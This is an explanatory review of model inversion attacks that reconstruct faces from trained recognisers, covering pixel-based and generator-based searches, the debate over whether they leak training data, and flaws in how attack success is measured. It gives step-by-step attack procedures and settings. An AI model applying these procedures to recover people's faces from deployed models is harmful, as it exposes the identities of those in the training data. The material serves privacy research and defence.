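The paper sets the stopping threshold at 0.99 but states the rule in two opposite ways. The pseudocode stops the search when the cost is at most 0.99, and the text stops it when the cost is at least 0.99. Neither seems right. With 40 people to choose from, a blank image probably has a confidence near 1/40 and a cost near 0.975, so the pseudocode's rule would end the search almost immediately. The text's rule would end it only if the confidence fell to 0.01 or lower. Presumably the search was meant to stop once the confidence reached 0.99.

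### Three recognisers and what came back

Fredrikson and colleagues used photographs from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, with ten black-and-white pictures of each of 40 people. They used seven pictures of each person for training and three for validation. They attacked three models. The first, softmax regression, computes each person's score as a weighted sum of the pixels and has no hidden layers. The second, a multilayer perceptron, had one hidden layer. The third was a stacked denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs, with a softmax layer on top.

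| Model | Hidden units | Error rate | Average time per face | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,000 | 4.2% | 21.6 minutes | 3,096 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1,000 and 300 | 3.3% | 11.5 minutes | 4,729 |

Only the autoencoder needed the clean-up step. For this model, the search changed the 1,000 values of the first hidden layer instead of the pixels. After each step, the program decoded these values into an image, removed noise, sharpened the image and encoded it again. The decoder is part of the attacked model and was trained on the same photographs, so it adds some information about what these faces look like. Even so, the average number of steps is close to the limit of 5,000, so many of the searches probably ran out of steps.

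The softmax model gave sharp, recognisable features, the perceptron gave a faint outline of them, and the autoencoder gave a much blurrier face. The pictures got worse as the networks got deeper, which limited what the attack could do to larger networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues later wrote in *The Secret Revealer* (2020) that earlier attempts to invert neural networks, even simple ones, had not produced convincing results, and they proposed an attack that uses a trained image generator.

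To test whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces, Fredrikson and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick each person out of a line-up. A worker saw one reconstruction and five photographs, and either chose a photograph or answered that the person was not in any of them. The person was in the line-up in 80% of the trials. In 10% of the trials, as a control, the workers saw a real photograph instead of a reconstruction.

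For the softmax model, the workers gave the right answer 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the person was in the line-up. The paper's introduction gives an average above 80% for all workers and close to 95% for skilled workers. The workers were less accurate with the other two models, but still at least twice as accurate as guessing among the six possible answers, which would be right about 17% of the time.

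The 95% figure covers only skilled workers, whom the researchers defined as those who had completed at least five of these tasks and got at least 75% of them right. Because they chose this group partly by its score on the test itself, the average over all workers is a better guide to how a new judge would do.

The target's photograph in the line-up came from the validation set, so a worker who chose correctly had matched the reconstruction to a picture the model had never trained on. The line-up is therefore a good test of whether the attack recovers a person's appearance, but it cannot show that the attack recovered a training photograph.

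### Attacking through scores alone, and rounding them

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the score. This takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,600 per step. At 70 milliseconds per query, one step takes 24 minutes, and Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that recovering a single face from either of the two deeper models would take 50 to 80 days. The attack on the softmax model took about a minute on average, and the images looked identical to those made with exact gradients.

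The researchers then tried rounding the scores that the softmax model returned. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, the face was no longer recognisable, and with rounding to the nearest 0.1, the attack produced no image. Rounding hides small changes. If changing one pixel moves the score from 0.0251 to 0.0253, both values round to the same number and the estimated gradient is zero. The defence does nothing against an attacker who has the weights. Fredrikson and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could adapt to it, for instance by making larger changes to many pixels at once.

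### Why the search returned a face

Only the autoencoder's clean-up favoured natural-looking images in this attack. The search used no blur and no penalty on rough texture, and searches without these on ImageNet networks had mostly produced unrecognisable patterns. The simplest of the three models shows why the result was different here.

In softmax regression, the score of person c is w_c·x plus a constant, where w_c holds one weight per pixel. The gradient of the probability is

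p_c(x) (w_c − Σ_k p_k(x) w_k)

so the first step from a blank image already gives a picture of the person's weights minus an average of everyone's weights. Those weights consist largely of photographs. For every picture x of person c, a training step adds a multiple of (1 − p_c(x)) x to w_c, and for every picture of someone else it subtracts a multiple of p_c(x) x. If the weights start near zero, w_c ends up as a weighted sum of the person's seven training photographs minus a weighted sum of the other people's. The search returns roughly this blend, and it looks smooth because the photographs are smooth and show the faces in similar positions.

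Such a blend is recognisable only if the photographs have a lot in common. The AT&T pictures of one person vary in lighting, expression and details such as glasses, but they are all close-ups of the same face, seen more or less from the front. A simple calculation shows how similar an average can then look to a training photograph. Suppose each photograph of a person is a common face plus an independent deviation of typical size s. The typical distances are:

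- between two photographs of the person: √2 s, or 1.41s
- between the average of seven training photographs and a new photograph: √(1 + 1/7) s, or 1.07s
- between that average and one of the seven: √(1 − 1/7) s, or 0.93s

The average of a class's photographs is closer to every photograph than the photographs are to each other. A reconstruction can therefore look very much like the training picture printed beside it without being a copy. The average is slightly closer to the training photographs than to new ones, but the difference shrinks as the class grows. With 1,300 photographs, both distances round to 1.00s.

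Later reruns on the same faces fit this account. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (2018) reports recovered images "very close to the original ones", but describes the attack as revealing statistical properties of samples with the same label. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) reports that the recovered faces became more similar to the training photographs as training went on, but that the attack already worked well after a few passes through the data. The paper's explanation is that the attack works as soon as the model generalises well enough. If so, a face can be recovered even if the network hasn't memorised individual photographs.

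### The class-average objection

This is why Shokri and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, considered the face a recognisable average and not recovered training data. They expected the attack to fail on other kinds of data, as it had on CIFAR-10. For instance, inverting a classifier of location traces would give an average of different people's movements that matches no single person's.

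They also argued that much of what the attacks reveal is not specific to the training set. The link between a patient's genes and the right dose of warfarin holds for all patients, not only those in the training set. The figures from the drug-dosing attack largely support this. Fredrikson and colleagues found in 2014 that the attack predicted VKORC1 only about three percentage points more accurately for patients in the training set than for other patients. About 19 of the 22 points by which it beat guessing therefore applied to other patients too. This small gap persisted when the researchers divided the patients differently.

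Melis and colleagues go further, arguing that when all members of a class look alike, similarity between the outputs and the training data "simply shows that ML works as it should". If one class of a face recogniser is Bob, and Bob wears glasses, the model has to represent something of what Bob looks like, including his glasses, and they doubt that a good classifier could or should hide this. They contrast this with a gender classifier trained on Bob's photographs, where an attacker who can infer that Alice appears in some of them has learned something that classifying gender does not require the model to reveal.

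Fredrikson and Jha, two of the three researchers behind the face attack, soon helped to formalise a similar standard in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). For attacks that infer a missing attribute, they and their co-authors define the attacker's advantage as success on people in the training data relative to success on the general population. They say that the earlier measure, which compared an attacker who has the model with one who does not, fails to isolate the risk to people in the training data.

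Another attack in the 2015 paper, on decision trees trained on survey answers, did better by this standard. It used published counts of how many respondents had followed each path through a tree. Every "yes" it inferred to a sensitive question was correct for people in the training data, although on one survey it found fewer than 1% of those who had answered "yes". It was much less precise for people outside the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues reported no such comparison for the faces.

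### The reply: a likeness is already a leak

Fredrikson and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker could identify the victim among a set of faces, without requiring the attacker to copy a photograph. The person harmed is someone who agreed to provide photographs for training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiffMI* that any image recognised as the same person is a privacy breach, even if visual details differ. Their attack starts from an embedding, the list of numbers that a recogniser computes from a photograph and stores for later comparison, and uses a trained image generator to produce a face. In a test against three other methods, face recognition systems matched its images to the right person more than 94% of the time on average, yet its score on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the original image, was the lowest of the four at 0.33. So an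 attack can recover an identity well without closely reproducing the original photograph. The people targeted don't need to be in the recogniser's training data, because the private data are the stored embeddings.

Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) make a legal version of the reply in *Algorithms that remember*. They argue that a model vulnerable to inversion could itself count as personal data, because European data protection law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company that passed on such a model without a legal basis would then probably be responsible for a data breach if someone inverted it. They cite the 95% line-up result among their evidence, but say that they knew of no documented attacks outside research.

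The two sides mean different things by "training data", and both can be right about the 2015 result. Shokri, Melis and their colleagues mean particular records, and they define a leak as whatever the model reveals about those records beyond what it reveals about similar ones. Fredrikson, Wang and their colleagues are concerned with information about the people the data describe. If someone removes one of Bob's seven photographs and retrains the recogniser, the attack will probably return nearly the same face, so it reveals little about that photograph. If someone removes all seven, the recogniser has no class for Bob and the attack cannot return his face at all. The attack therefore reveals a lot about people, but only those in the training set.

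Melis and colleagues make a related distinction about differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one unit of data hardly changes the trained model. If the unit is a single record, they say, the guarantee limits an attacker's ability to tell whether that record was in the training set, but it does not prevent inferences about a group of records. If the unit is everything one participant contributed, the guarantee limits all the attacks they consider. For a face recogniser, the person seems the more sensible unit, since few people would care which of their photographs an attacker had reconstructed if the result showed their face.

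However, the reply depends on each class being a person. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, give the example of a classifier that diagnoses diseases. A typical image for one disease shows what doctors already know and reveals nothing about any patient, so an attacker would have to recover an individual patient's image. They argue that even for faces, individual photographs can reveal details that a general likeness doesn't, such as a person's usual hairstyles, accessories and expressions. The blend that made the 2015 faces recognisable removes much of this detail.

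## Searching inside an image generator

The 2015 face attack failed on deeper networks. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran it on three deep face recognisers, the recognisers gave every resulting image the intended label, but a second classifier matched none of the images to the right person. The images were adversarial examples.

The solution was to search over something other than pixels. An image generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers w, called the code, into a picture. The search changes the code and leaves the weights of both networks fixed:

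minimise over w: −log P(y | G(w)) + λR(w)

P(y | G(w)) is the probability the attacked network assigns to class y for the generated picture, and R(w) penalises codes that lead to implausible pictures. The gradient passes back through the attacked network to the picture, then through the generator to the code. Every candidate is a picture the generator can produce, which largely rules out static.

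A generator also provides the estimate of p(image) that a classifier lacks. By Bayes' rule,

p(image | y) is proportional to P(y | image) × p(image).

The classifier gives the first factor, and the generator stands in for the second. If R(w) is −log p(w) and λ is 1, the search is for the most probable code given the class. However, which images count as probable depends on the generator's own training photographs, which are not the ones the attacker wants.

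### The first generator-based searches

Generator-based search began as a way to visualise networks. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained to turn the activations of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, back into ImageNet photographs. They trained it to make pictures that would match the original photographs, produce the same activations, and pass as real to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated pictures from photographs. Training a generator against a discriminator is the idea behind generative adversarial networks (GANs).

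The search maximised a unit's activation minus 0.005 times the length of the code, and kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. Searches over codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers, where each number describes a small patch of the image, gave repeated fragments. Searches over codes from a later layer, where each number depends on the whole image, gave coherent objects. So the scrambled pictures from earlier searches were partly caused by the search method, and didn't show that classifiers ignore how the parts of an object fit together.

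Unlike the earlier visualisation papers, this one included a search for copies. Nguyen and colleagues took a sample of synthetic images and retrieved the most similar training image of the same class for each, comparing both pixels and activations. They found no evidence of memorised training images.

They also examined how the make-up of a class affects its picture. Searches for "school bus" tended to show a bus off to one side, and only 2% of the training photographs in that class showed the standard view of a whole bus. The share was 49% for "brambling", a bird that the search drew well. When the researchers moved the standard views from five such classes into new classes and retrained, the search drew whole buses and standing dogs for the new classes. With about 1,300 photographs per class, 2% is about 26 photographs, and these had no visible effect on the result before the split. We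 would expect this if the search returns what is common in a class.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained two networks on 10% and 25% of ImageNet until they classified every training image correctly. These networks had memorised their examples and did badly on new images, with accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%. The pictures generated from them were recognisable but worse than those from a network that reached 57.4% on new images. If the search retrieved memorised photographs, the overfitted networks should have given the better pictures, so this result is further evidence that it does not.

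### From visualisation to attack

Zhang and colleagues turned the method into an attack on privacy. Their attacker needs the recogniser's weights and a collection of unlabelled public photographs, which need not include the people under attack. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a GAN on the public photographs. Besides the usual goals, reward the generator if different codes lead to different activations in the attacked network. Otherwise that network might respond to many codes in the same way, and the search couldn't choose between them.
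2. Start from a random code z and take 1,500 gradient steps to minimise −D(G(z)) − 100 log P(y | G(z)), where D is the discriminator's score for realism.
3. Repeat this from five random codes, and keep the result to which the attacked network gives the highest probability.

The researchers trained the recognisers on 30,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 people, cropped and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the GAN on photographs of other people. As a control, they generated faces from the public data alone, without the recogniser. The table gives attack accuracy, followed by the share of reconstructions for which the second classifier's top five predictions include the right person.

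| Recogniser | Pixel search of 2015 | Public data alone | Generator-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 28% / 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 46% / 76% |

The control matters more than the comparison with the old attack, because a GAN produces convincing faces whether or not anyone attacks a recogniser. A realistic picture therefore doesn't prove that the attack recovered someone's identity. Since the public data alone never led to the right person, the information about identity must have come from the recogniser. The attack also worked on other classifiers, where accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for handwritten digits and from 14% to 71% for chest X-rays. Those classes are digits and diseases, so we can learn little from these figures about any one writer or patient.

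### Does a better model leak more?

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that links a model's predictive power to its vulnerability. Split an input into a sensitive part s and a part r that the attacker may already know, such as the background of a photograph. The predictive power of s under a model f, for class y, is

U_f = the average of log [ p_f(y | s, r) / p_f(y | r) ]

over values of s drawn from the true distribution p(s | y, r). It measures how much the sensitive part helps the model to predict the class. The attacker combines the model with general knowledge of how common each s is:

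p_f(s | y, r) = p_f(y | s, r) p(s | r) / p_f(y | r)

The theorem states that if one model's U_f is at least as high as another's for every class, the attacker's distribution is at least as close to the true one with the first model as with the second. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The proof consists of putting the attacker's formula into the definition of the divergence, which gives

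KL(truth, attacker's distribution) = KL(truth, general knowledge) − U_f

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so each gain in predictive power reduces the attacker's error by the same amount.

For example, suppose a recogniser distinguishes Bob from Ann, who appear equally often. Half of all the photographs show glasses, and so do 90% of Bob's. If the model gives Bob a probability of 0.9 for photographs with glasses and 0.1 for those without, the attacker correctly infers that 90% of Bob's photographs show glasses. If the model always gives 0.5, the attacker infers 50%, which is the rate they already knew for all photographs. If the model is overconfident and gives 0.99 and 0.01, the attacker infers 99%, which is too high. The overconfident model's U_f is 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the accurate model.

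The overconfident model shows why the theorem doesn't contradict Yeom and colleagues' finding that the risk to people in the training data grows with overfitting. Yeom and colleagues ask what an attacker learns about particular training records, while Zhang and colleagues ask how well the attacker learns the distribution of a class. A model that has memorised its training photographs so closely that it predicts new ones poorly is a worse source for learning that distribution.

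The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the attacker knows the general distribution p(s | r) exactly and recovers the whole distribution p_f(s | y, r). A real search uses an imperfect generator and returns a few high-scoring points, so Zhang and colleagues tested the link by experiment. They varied the number of training images per class and trained with and without dropout and batch normalisation, two standard techniques that improve generalisation. In general, the attack did better on the models with more predictive power. The theorem seems to explain class-level recovery convincingly, but it doesn't cover sample-level recovery.

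The same distinction helps to interpret their finding on differential privacy. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients, and a smaller ε means a stricter privacy guarantee. Zhang and colleagues couldn't train useful face recognisers this way, so they trained digit classifiers with ε from about 10 down to 0.1 and attacked them with the centre of each digit covered. At every setting, the attack filled in the gap more accurately than was possible with public data alone, and it sometimes did better under a stricter guarantee. They conclude that standard differential privacy does little to prevent such attacks.

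This is true, but the guarantee only limits the influence of a single training image. It isn't designed to hide what a class looks like, and a digit classifier learns what a "3" looks like from thousands of images. The experiment doesn't test a face recogniser whose guarantee covers all the photographs of one person, which is the case where Melis and colleagues would expect protection.

### Attacks with a ready-made generator

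The 2020 attack needs a GAN trained with the attacked network in view, and it works at low resolution. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, removed both limits. Their attacker still needs the network's weights, but can download a public generator, StyleGAN2, and use it against any face recogniser. The attacker should also know roughly how the private photographs are cropped. The attack has three stages:

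1. Draw 2,000 random codes, generate a face from each, and keep the 200 that the recogniser already rates highest for the target person.
2. Improve each of the 200 codes by gradient steps. Before each step, crop the picture at random, so that a high score can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
3. Apply 100 random crops to each finished picture, and keep the 50 pictures whose average score stays highest.

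The final selection stage is necessary because a generator doesn't rule out adversarial examples. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that look quite different from one another and from the target, yet all score close to 1 for that person. Under random crops, their average scores fall almost to zero. Removing the selection stage lowered attack accuracy from 94.0% to 80.5%.

Struppek and colleagues also had the search minimise the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry, instead of −log P. The gradient of −log P with respect to the target's raw score is P − 1, which approaches zero as P approaches 1, so a search can reach a high P and stop while the picture still shows mostly the face it started from. The gradient of the Poincaré distance stays large for longer. Going back to −log P lowered the accuracy to 76.0%.

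They then compared their attack with three earlier ones on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of actors. One of these, from *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022), searches for a distribution of codes for each person, so that the results are varied as well as accurate. All the attacks used generators trained on FFHQ, a set of portraits from the photo site Flickr.

| Attack on a ResNet-18 | Attack accuracy |
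|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 13.1% |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | 5.7% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Struppek and colleagues | 88.5% |

The earlier attacks had mostly used public and private photographs from the same collection. FFHQ shows whole heads with a background, while FaceScrub mainly shows faces, and this mismatch probably explains much of the drop for the first attack. The new attack was also fast, producing 200 pictures of a person in about five minutes on a single graphics processor.

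### What comes from the generator

Attack accuracy measures whether a picture matches someone's identity, but the picture also has hair, clothes, skin and a background. The generator has to fill these in even if the recogniser contains no information about them. Struppek and colleagues say that their attack must plausibly fill in missing parts of the head, clothing and background, since the private photographs mostly don't include them.

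Fine detail also has to come from the generator. The finished colour pictures measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 3.1 million numbers, but the recogniser receives them reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The reduction removes the exact texture of skin and the paths of single hairs, so the recogniser cannot have determined them.

More generally, if two pictures differ only in a feature that doesn't affect P(y | image), Bayes' formula ranks them by p(image), which comes from the public photographs. For example, if a person has an unusual hairstyle that the recogniser ignores, the search will tend to give them a common one. Someone looking at the result can't tell which features come from the recogniser and which come from the public photographs.

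One way to distinguish the classifier's contribution from the generator's is to keep the same generator and change the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had shuffled quarters for one network, swapped colours for another and blurring for the third. With the same generator each time, the search returned cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes. The generator had learned from ordinary photographs, so these oddities came from the classifiers.

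Another way is to measure how well the generator does without the classifier. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a photograph of the target with the centre of the face covered. A generator that filled the gap from public data alone reached an attack accuracy of 34%, and the full attack reached 78% to 82%. Nearly half of the full attack's accuracy therefore needed no access to the recogniser. When the attacker had no photograph, the researchers checked individual traits with separate classifiers. Using the recogniser raised the accuracy for gender from 51% to 74% and for a moustache from 70% to 88%, but only from 61% to 70% for whether the person was young. So the generator may have determined what the picture shows even for traits that one would expect a face recogniser to capture.

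Researchers have also kept the same recogniser and changed the public photographs. Zhang and colleagues used PubFig83 as a more distant source, which has more faces with sunglasses than CelebA. Struppek and colleagues used MetFaces, which consists of faces from works of art.

| Private photographs and recogniser | Generator's photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, VGG16 | CelebA, other people | 78% |
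| CelebA, VGG16 | PubFig83 | 48% |
| CelebA, VGG16 | PubFig83, aligned and cropped | 67% |
| FaceScrub, ResNeSt-101 | FFHQ | 94.0% |
| FaceScrub, ResNeSt-101 | MetFaces | 75.0% |
| CelebA, ResNeSt-101 | FFHQ | 83.0% |
| CelebA, ResNeSt-101 | MetFaces | 37.1% |

The first three rows apparently come from the test with a covered photograph, since the pixel search figures in the same comparison match that test, so they are not comparable with the rest. In both experiments, a more distant source lowers accuracy, and just aligning the faces recovers much of the loss. The amount of public data mattered less. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reducing it from 1,000 people to 100 lowered accuracy by at most seven percentage points.

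The recognisers were the same within each group of rows, so the information they contained about each person didn't change. The generator limited how much of that information the search could turn into a picture. A low attack accuracy may therefore mean only that the attacker had the wrong generator.

The opposite worry is that the generator's training data may already include photographs of the person being attacked. Many of these experiments target photographs of celebrities, who may also appear in public collections. Wang and colleagues checked for this overlap in DiffMI, their attack on stored face embeddings, and found that only 26 of the 30,000 photographs used to train their generator showed people they were attacking. They then attacked 1,000 photographs from the generator's own training domain, and the overlap gave little benefit. An embedding describes one photograph in some detail,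 though, so the generator may matter more when the attacker has only a classifier and a name.

### Stronger attacks, and why the generator helps

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain geometrically why a generator makes such a difference. Let J be the table that records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes slightly, and let g be the gradient with respect to the pixels. A small gradient step in the code changes the picture by an amount proportional to

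−J Jᵀ g

Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes every part of the gradient g that points away from images the generator can produce. Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient remains by taking the cosine of the angle between g and its projection onto the directions available to the generator. A cosine of 1 means nothing is lost. For a code of k numbers and an image of d numbers, a random direction has a cosine of about √(k/d), which is 0.06 when k = 512 and d = 150,528. Recognisers trained in the usual way scored only slightly above this random level. Almost all of the raw gradient is therefore noise for the attacker, which helps to explain why searches over pixels end in static.

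Peng and colleagues used this to improve existing attacks. Their method, AlignMI, computes the gradient for several slightly altered copies of the picture and averages the results, so the noise partly cancels out. Other recent attacks use the generator differently. *IF-GMI* (2024) searches over the activations inside StyleGAN2 as well as its code, which lets it draw a wider range of faces. *PPDG* (2024) addresses the low probability that a fixed public generator will produce actual private data, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to differences between the public and private photographs.

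The largest recent gain came from much simpler changes. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the generator from the Plug & Play attack but made the search's initial steps ten times as large. They also replaced the Poincaré distance with a version of −log P that sets the target for the chosen class at about 1.05 instead of 1, with slightly negative targets for the other classes. The gradient is then P − 1.05, which cannot reach zero because P never exceeds 1. On an ordinary ResNet-152, attack accuracy rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for FaceScrub and from 45.9% to 69.5% for CelebA. The recognisers were the same, so by this measure the older figures had underestimated what the attack could get from them. The next section examines how reliable the measure is.

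Attackers may not need gradients. Struppek and colleagues had left this question open, but *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the labels a model returns. The attacker uses these labels to train a diffusion model to draw typical images of each person.

These attacks do not recover the training photographs themselves. Struppek and colleagues say that their attack doesn't aim to recreate them, and that if the generator was trained on different photographs, probably no code will produce a close match, in which case a better search would not help. Li and colleagues scored how closely attacks reconstruct each training image and found that even the most advanced attack failed on many of them.

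### Diffusion models in visualisation

Researchers who visualise networks have also adopted newer generators. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, draws the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture for the chosen class. The gradient passes back to a set of numbers that influence which words the language model picks. A second language model then looks for patterns in the results and describes in plain text what the classifier seems to rely on.

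DEXTER's readable words and realistic pictures are clear advantages for explaining a classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare its pictures with those of DiffExplainer, an earlier method that steers the same kind of generator with numbers instead of words. Participants more often saw a match in meaning and context in DEXTER's pictures, and a match in shape, texture and colour in DiffExplainer's.

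Zhou and colleagues object that text is an information bottleneck. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 30,000 carry at most about 74 bits. The classifier influences the picture only through those words, and Stable Diffusion supplies everything else. Such a search could reveal that photographs in a class often show snow, but it couldn't reproduce an unknown face. Zhou and colleagues instead use the activation of the unit under study to steer the diffusion process directly, so the network can affect details that words can't describe.

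## Checking whether the reconstructed faces show the right person

*MIBench* (2024), a benchmark for model inversion attacks, calls attack accuracy the "primary measurement". The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) states the assumption behind this measure, which is that an attack exposes more private information when a second classifier assigns more of its reconstructions to the intended class. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption and found that the second classifier often assigns faces to the intended class even when they don't look like the right person.

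### Why a second classifier can make the same mistake

Researchers use a second classifier to catch pictures that exploit quirks of the attacked network. They usually give it a different architecture but train it on the same private photographs for the same task, such as telling 530 actors apart. Networks trained this way tend to learn similar cues, which is why fooling images made for one ImageNet network often got the same label from another.

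*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. In a Type II example, the classifier's answer changes even though the attacker has altered the image too slightly for people to care. In a Type I example, the attacker alters the image so much that people would give it a new label, but the classifier's answer stays the same. In one of the paper's Type I examples, a handwritten 3 has become an 8, and the classifier still labels it a 3. The names come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive.

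Tang and colleagues trace Type I examples to "missing features", which people use but the classifier does not. They trained a network to classify points in 100 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 0.8 or radius 1. The network had only 90 hidden units, so it ignored ten directions, yet it made fewer than one error per 10,000 random points. Moving a point from the inner sphere along the ignored directions takes it to the outer sphere without changing the network's output. A face recogniser might likewise distinguish its 530 people without using the shape of the jaw. The generator would then determine the jaw in the reconstruction, and a second recogniser that also ignored jaws would accept the face even if the jaw was wrong.

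Ho and colleagues show that a failed reconstruction meets the same formal conditions. Let T be the attacked network, E the second classifier, x a private photograph of person y, x′ the reconstruction, and O an ideal observer. A reconstruction that shows the wrong face but passes the standard test satisfies

T(x′) = T(x) = y

E(x′) = E(x) = y

O(x′) ≠ O(x)

The conditions on T and O define a Type I adversarial example against T, and the condition on E means that the example has transferred to the second classifier. Both kinds of attack can also use the same method, maximising a class's probability with the weights fixed. However, any wrong face with the right label fits this definition, so we can't tell from the definition alone how common such faces are or what causes them.

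### Comparing failed reconstructions with strangers

To test whether the search causes the false positives, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not show the target, according to a new judge described below. As a control, they took the same number of photographs of strangers from FFHQ and assigned each a random identity from the private data. They then counted how often the second classifier labelled the reconstructions as their targets and the photographs as their assigned identities.

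| Attack and private data | Second classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

PLGMI is an attack whose generator takes the class as an extra input. The figures are from the 2026 revision; the 2025 version gave 90.09% for InceptionV3 and 99.49% for FaceNet112. A random guess among 530 identities would be right 0.19% of the time, so the strangers passed at rates not far from chance. Using MaxViT, an architecture that earlier studies had not tried as a judge, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

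The search must therefore have added something to the pictures that both classifiers respond to. Ho and colleagues attribute the false positives to adversarial features. The control doesn't fully establish that explanation, because a random stranger has neither adversarial features nor any particular resemblance to the target. A reconstruction might have the target's eyebrows and hairline on an otherwise wrong face. The second classifier only picks the best match among 530 people, so it could accept that face even if nobody would mistake it for the target. Photographs of look-alikes would be a better control. If the second classifier accepted them almost as often as the reconstructions, partial resemblance could explain much of the result.

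### A multimodal model as the judge

The new evaluator is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text. It receives a reconstruction and four real photographs of the target, and has to decide whether they show the same person. Its instructions are to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. It was not trained to classify these particular people, so a picture optimised against the attacked network should be less likely to get a false yes. Evaluating all 71,880 reconstructions cost about $20.75.

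Ho and colleagues first tested the judge, Gemini, on real photographs. Gemini answered yes for 94.88% of the CelebA photographs and 93.84% of the FaceScrub photographs that showed the right person. It also answered yes for 8.25% and 4.41%, respectively, of those that showed someone else.

They then compared Gemini with the standard test in 26 set-ups, 22 with ordinary classifiers and four with classifiers trained to resist attack. The false-positive rate is the share of reconstructions rejected by Gemini that the second classifier accepts. For the ordinary classifiers, it ranged from 41% to 99%, with a median of about 78%. A high rate matters less if Gemini rejected few reconstructions, so the last column below gives the share of apparent successes that Gemini rejected, calculated from the published rates.

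| Attack and attacked network | Private data | Generator's data | Accepted by second classifier | Accepted by Gemini | Apparent successes rejected by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 71% |
| Plug & Play, MaxViT | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 79.5% | 30.2% | 68% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 65% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 98% |
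| PLGMI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 98.7% | 73.7% | 26% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 90.1% | 79.9% | 20% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.1% | 55.3% | 44% |

LOMMA searches against extra networks as well as the attacked one, so that the result is less specific to a single network. Its success rate of 79.9% is the highest of any attack in the Gemini evaluation. Attacks on CelebA still recover many likenesses under this new test when the generator is trained on images from the same collection, but most of the apparent successes on FaceScrub disappear.

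The second classifier's decisions are also a poor guide to Gemini's. In the first row, it accepted about 95% of the faces that Gemini accepted and 90% of those that Gemini rejected. In the PLGMI row, it accepted the faces Gemini rejected slightly more often than those Gemini accepted. The two tests also do not always rank networks in the same order. Attack accuracy is 12 percentage points lower for MaxViT than for ResNet-18, but Gemini accepted slightly more of the faces reconstructed from MaxViT. A rise in attack accuracy may therefore overstate or understate the gain in likeness.

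The problem also occurs with images other than faces and with attacks that don't use gradients. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the second classifier accepted 66% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 45%. An attack that sees only the labels a face recogniser returns scored 80.9% on the standard test and 72.9% with Gemini, with a false-positive rate of 79%.

False positives can also make a defence look more effective than it is at hiding people's appearance. One defence trains only the later layers of a ResNet-101 on the private photographs and keeps the earlier layers as trained on public data. It reduced attack accuracy from 84.7% to 34.2%, but the share of faces Gemini accepted fell only from 28.7% to 25.1%. Ho and colleagues suggest that this defence gives the attacked network different early features from the second classifier's, so fewer false positives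 transfer. Another defence removes some of the skip connections, which let signals bypass layers. Attack accuracy stayed higher, at 43.5%, but Gemini accepted only 19.5% of the faces.

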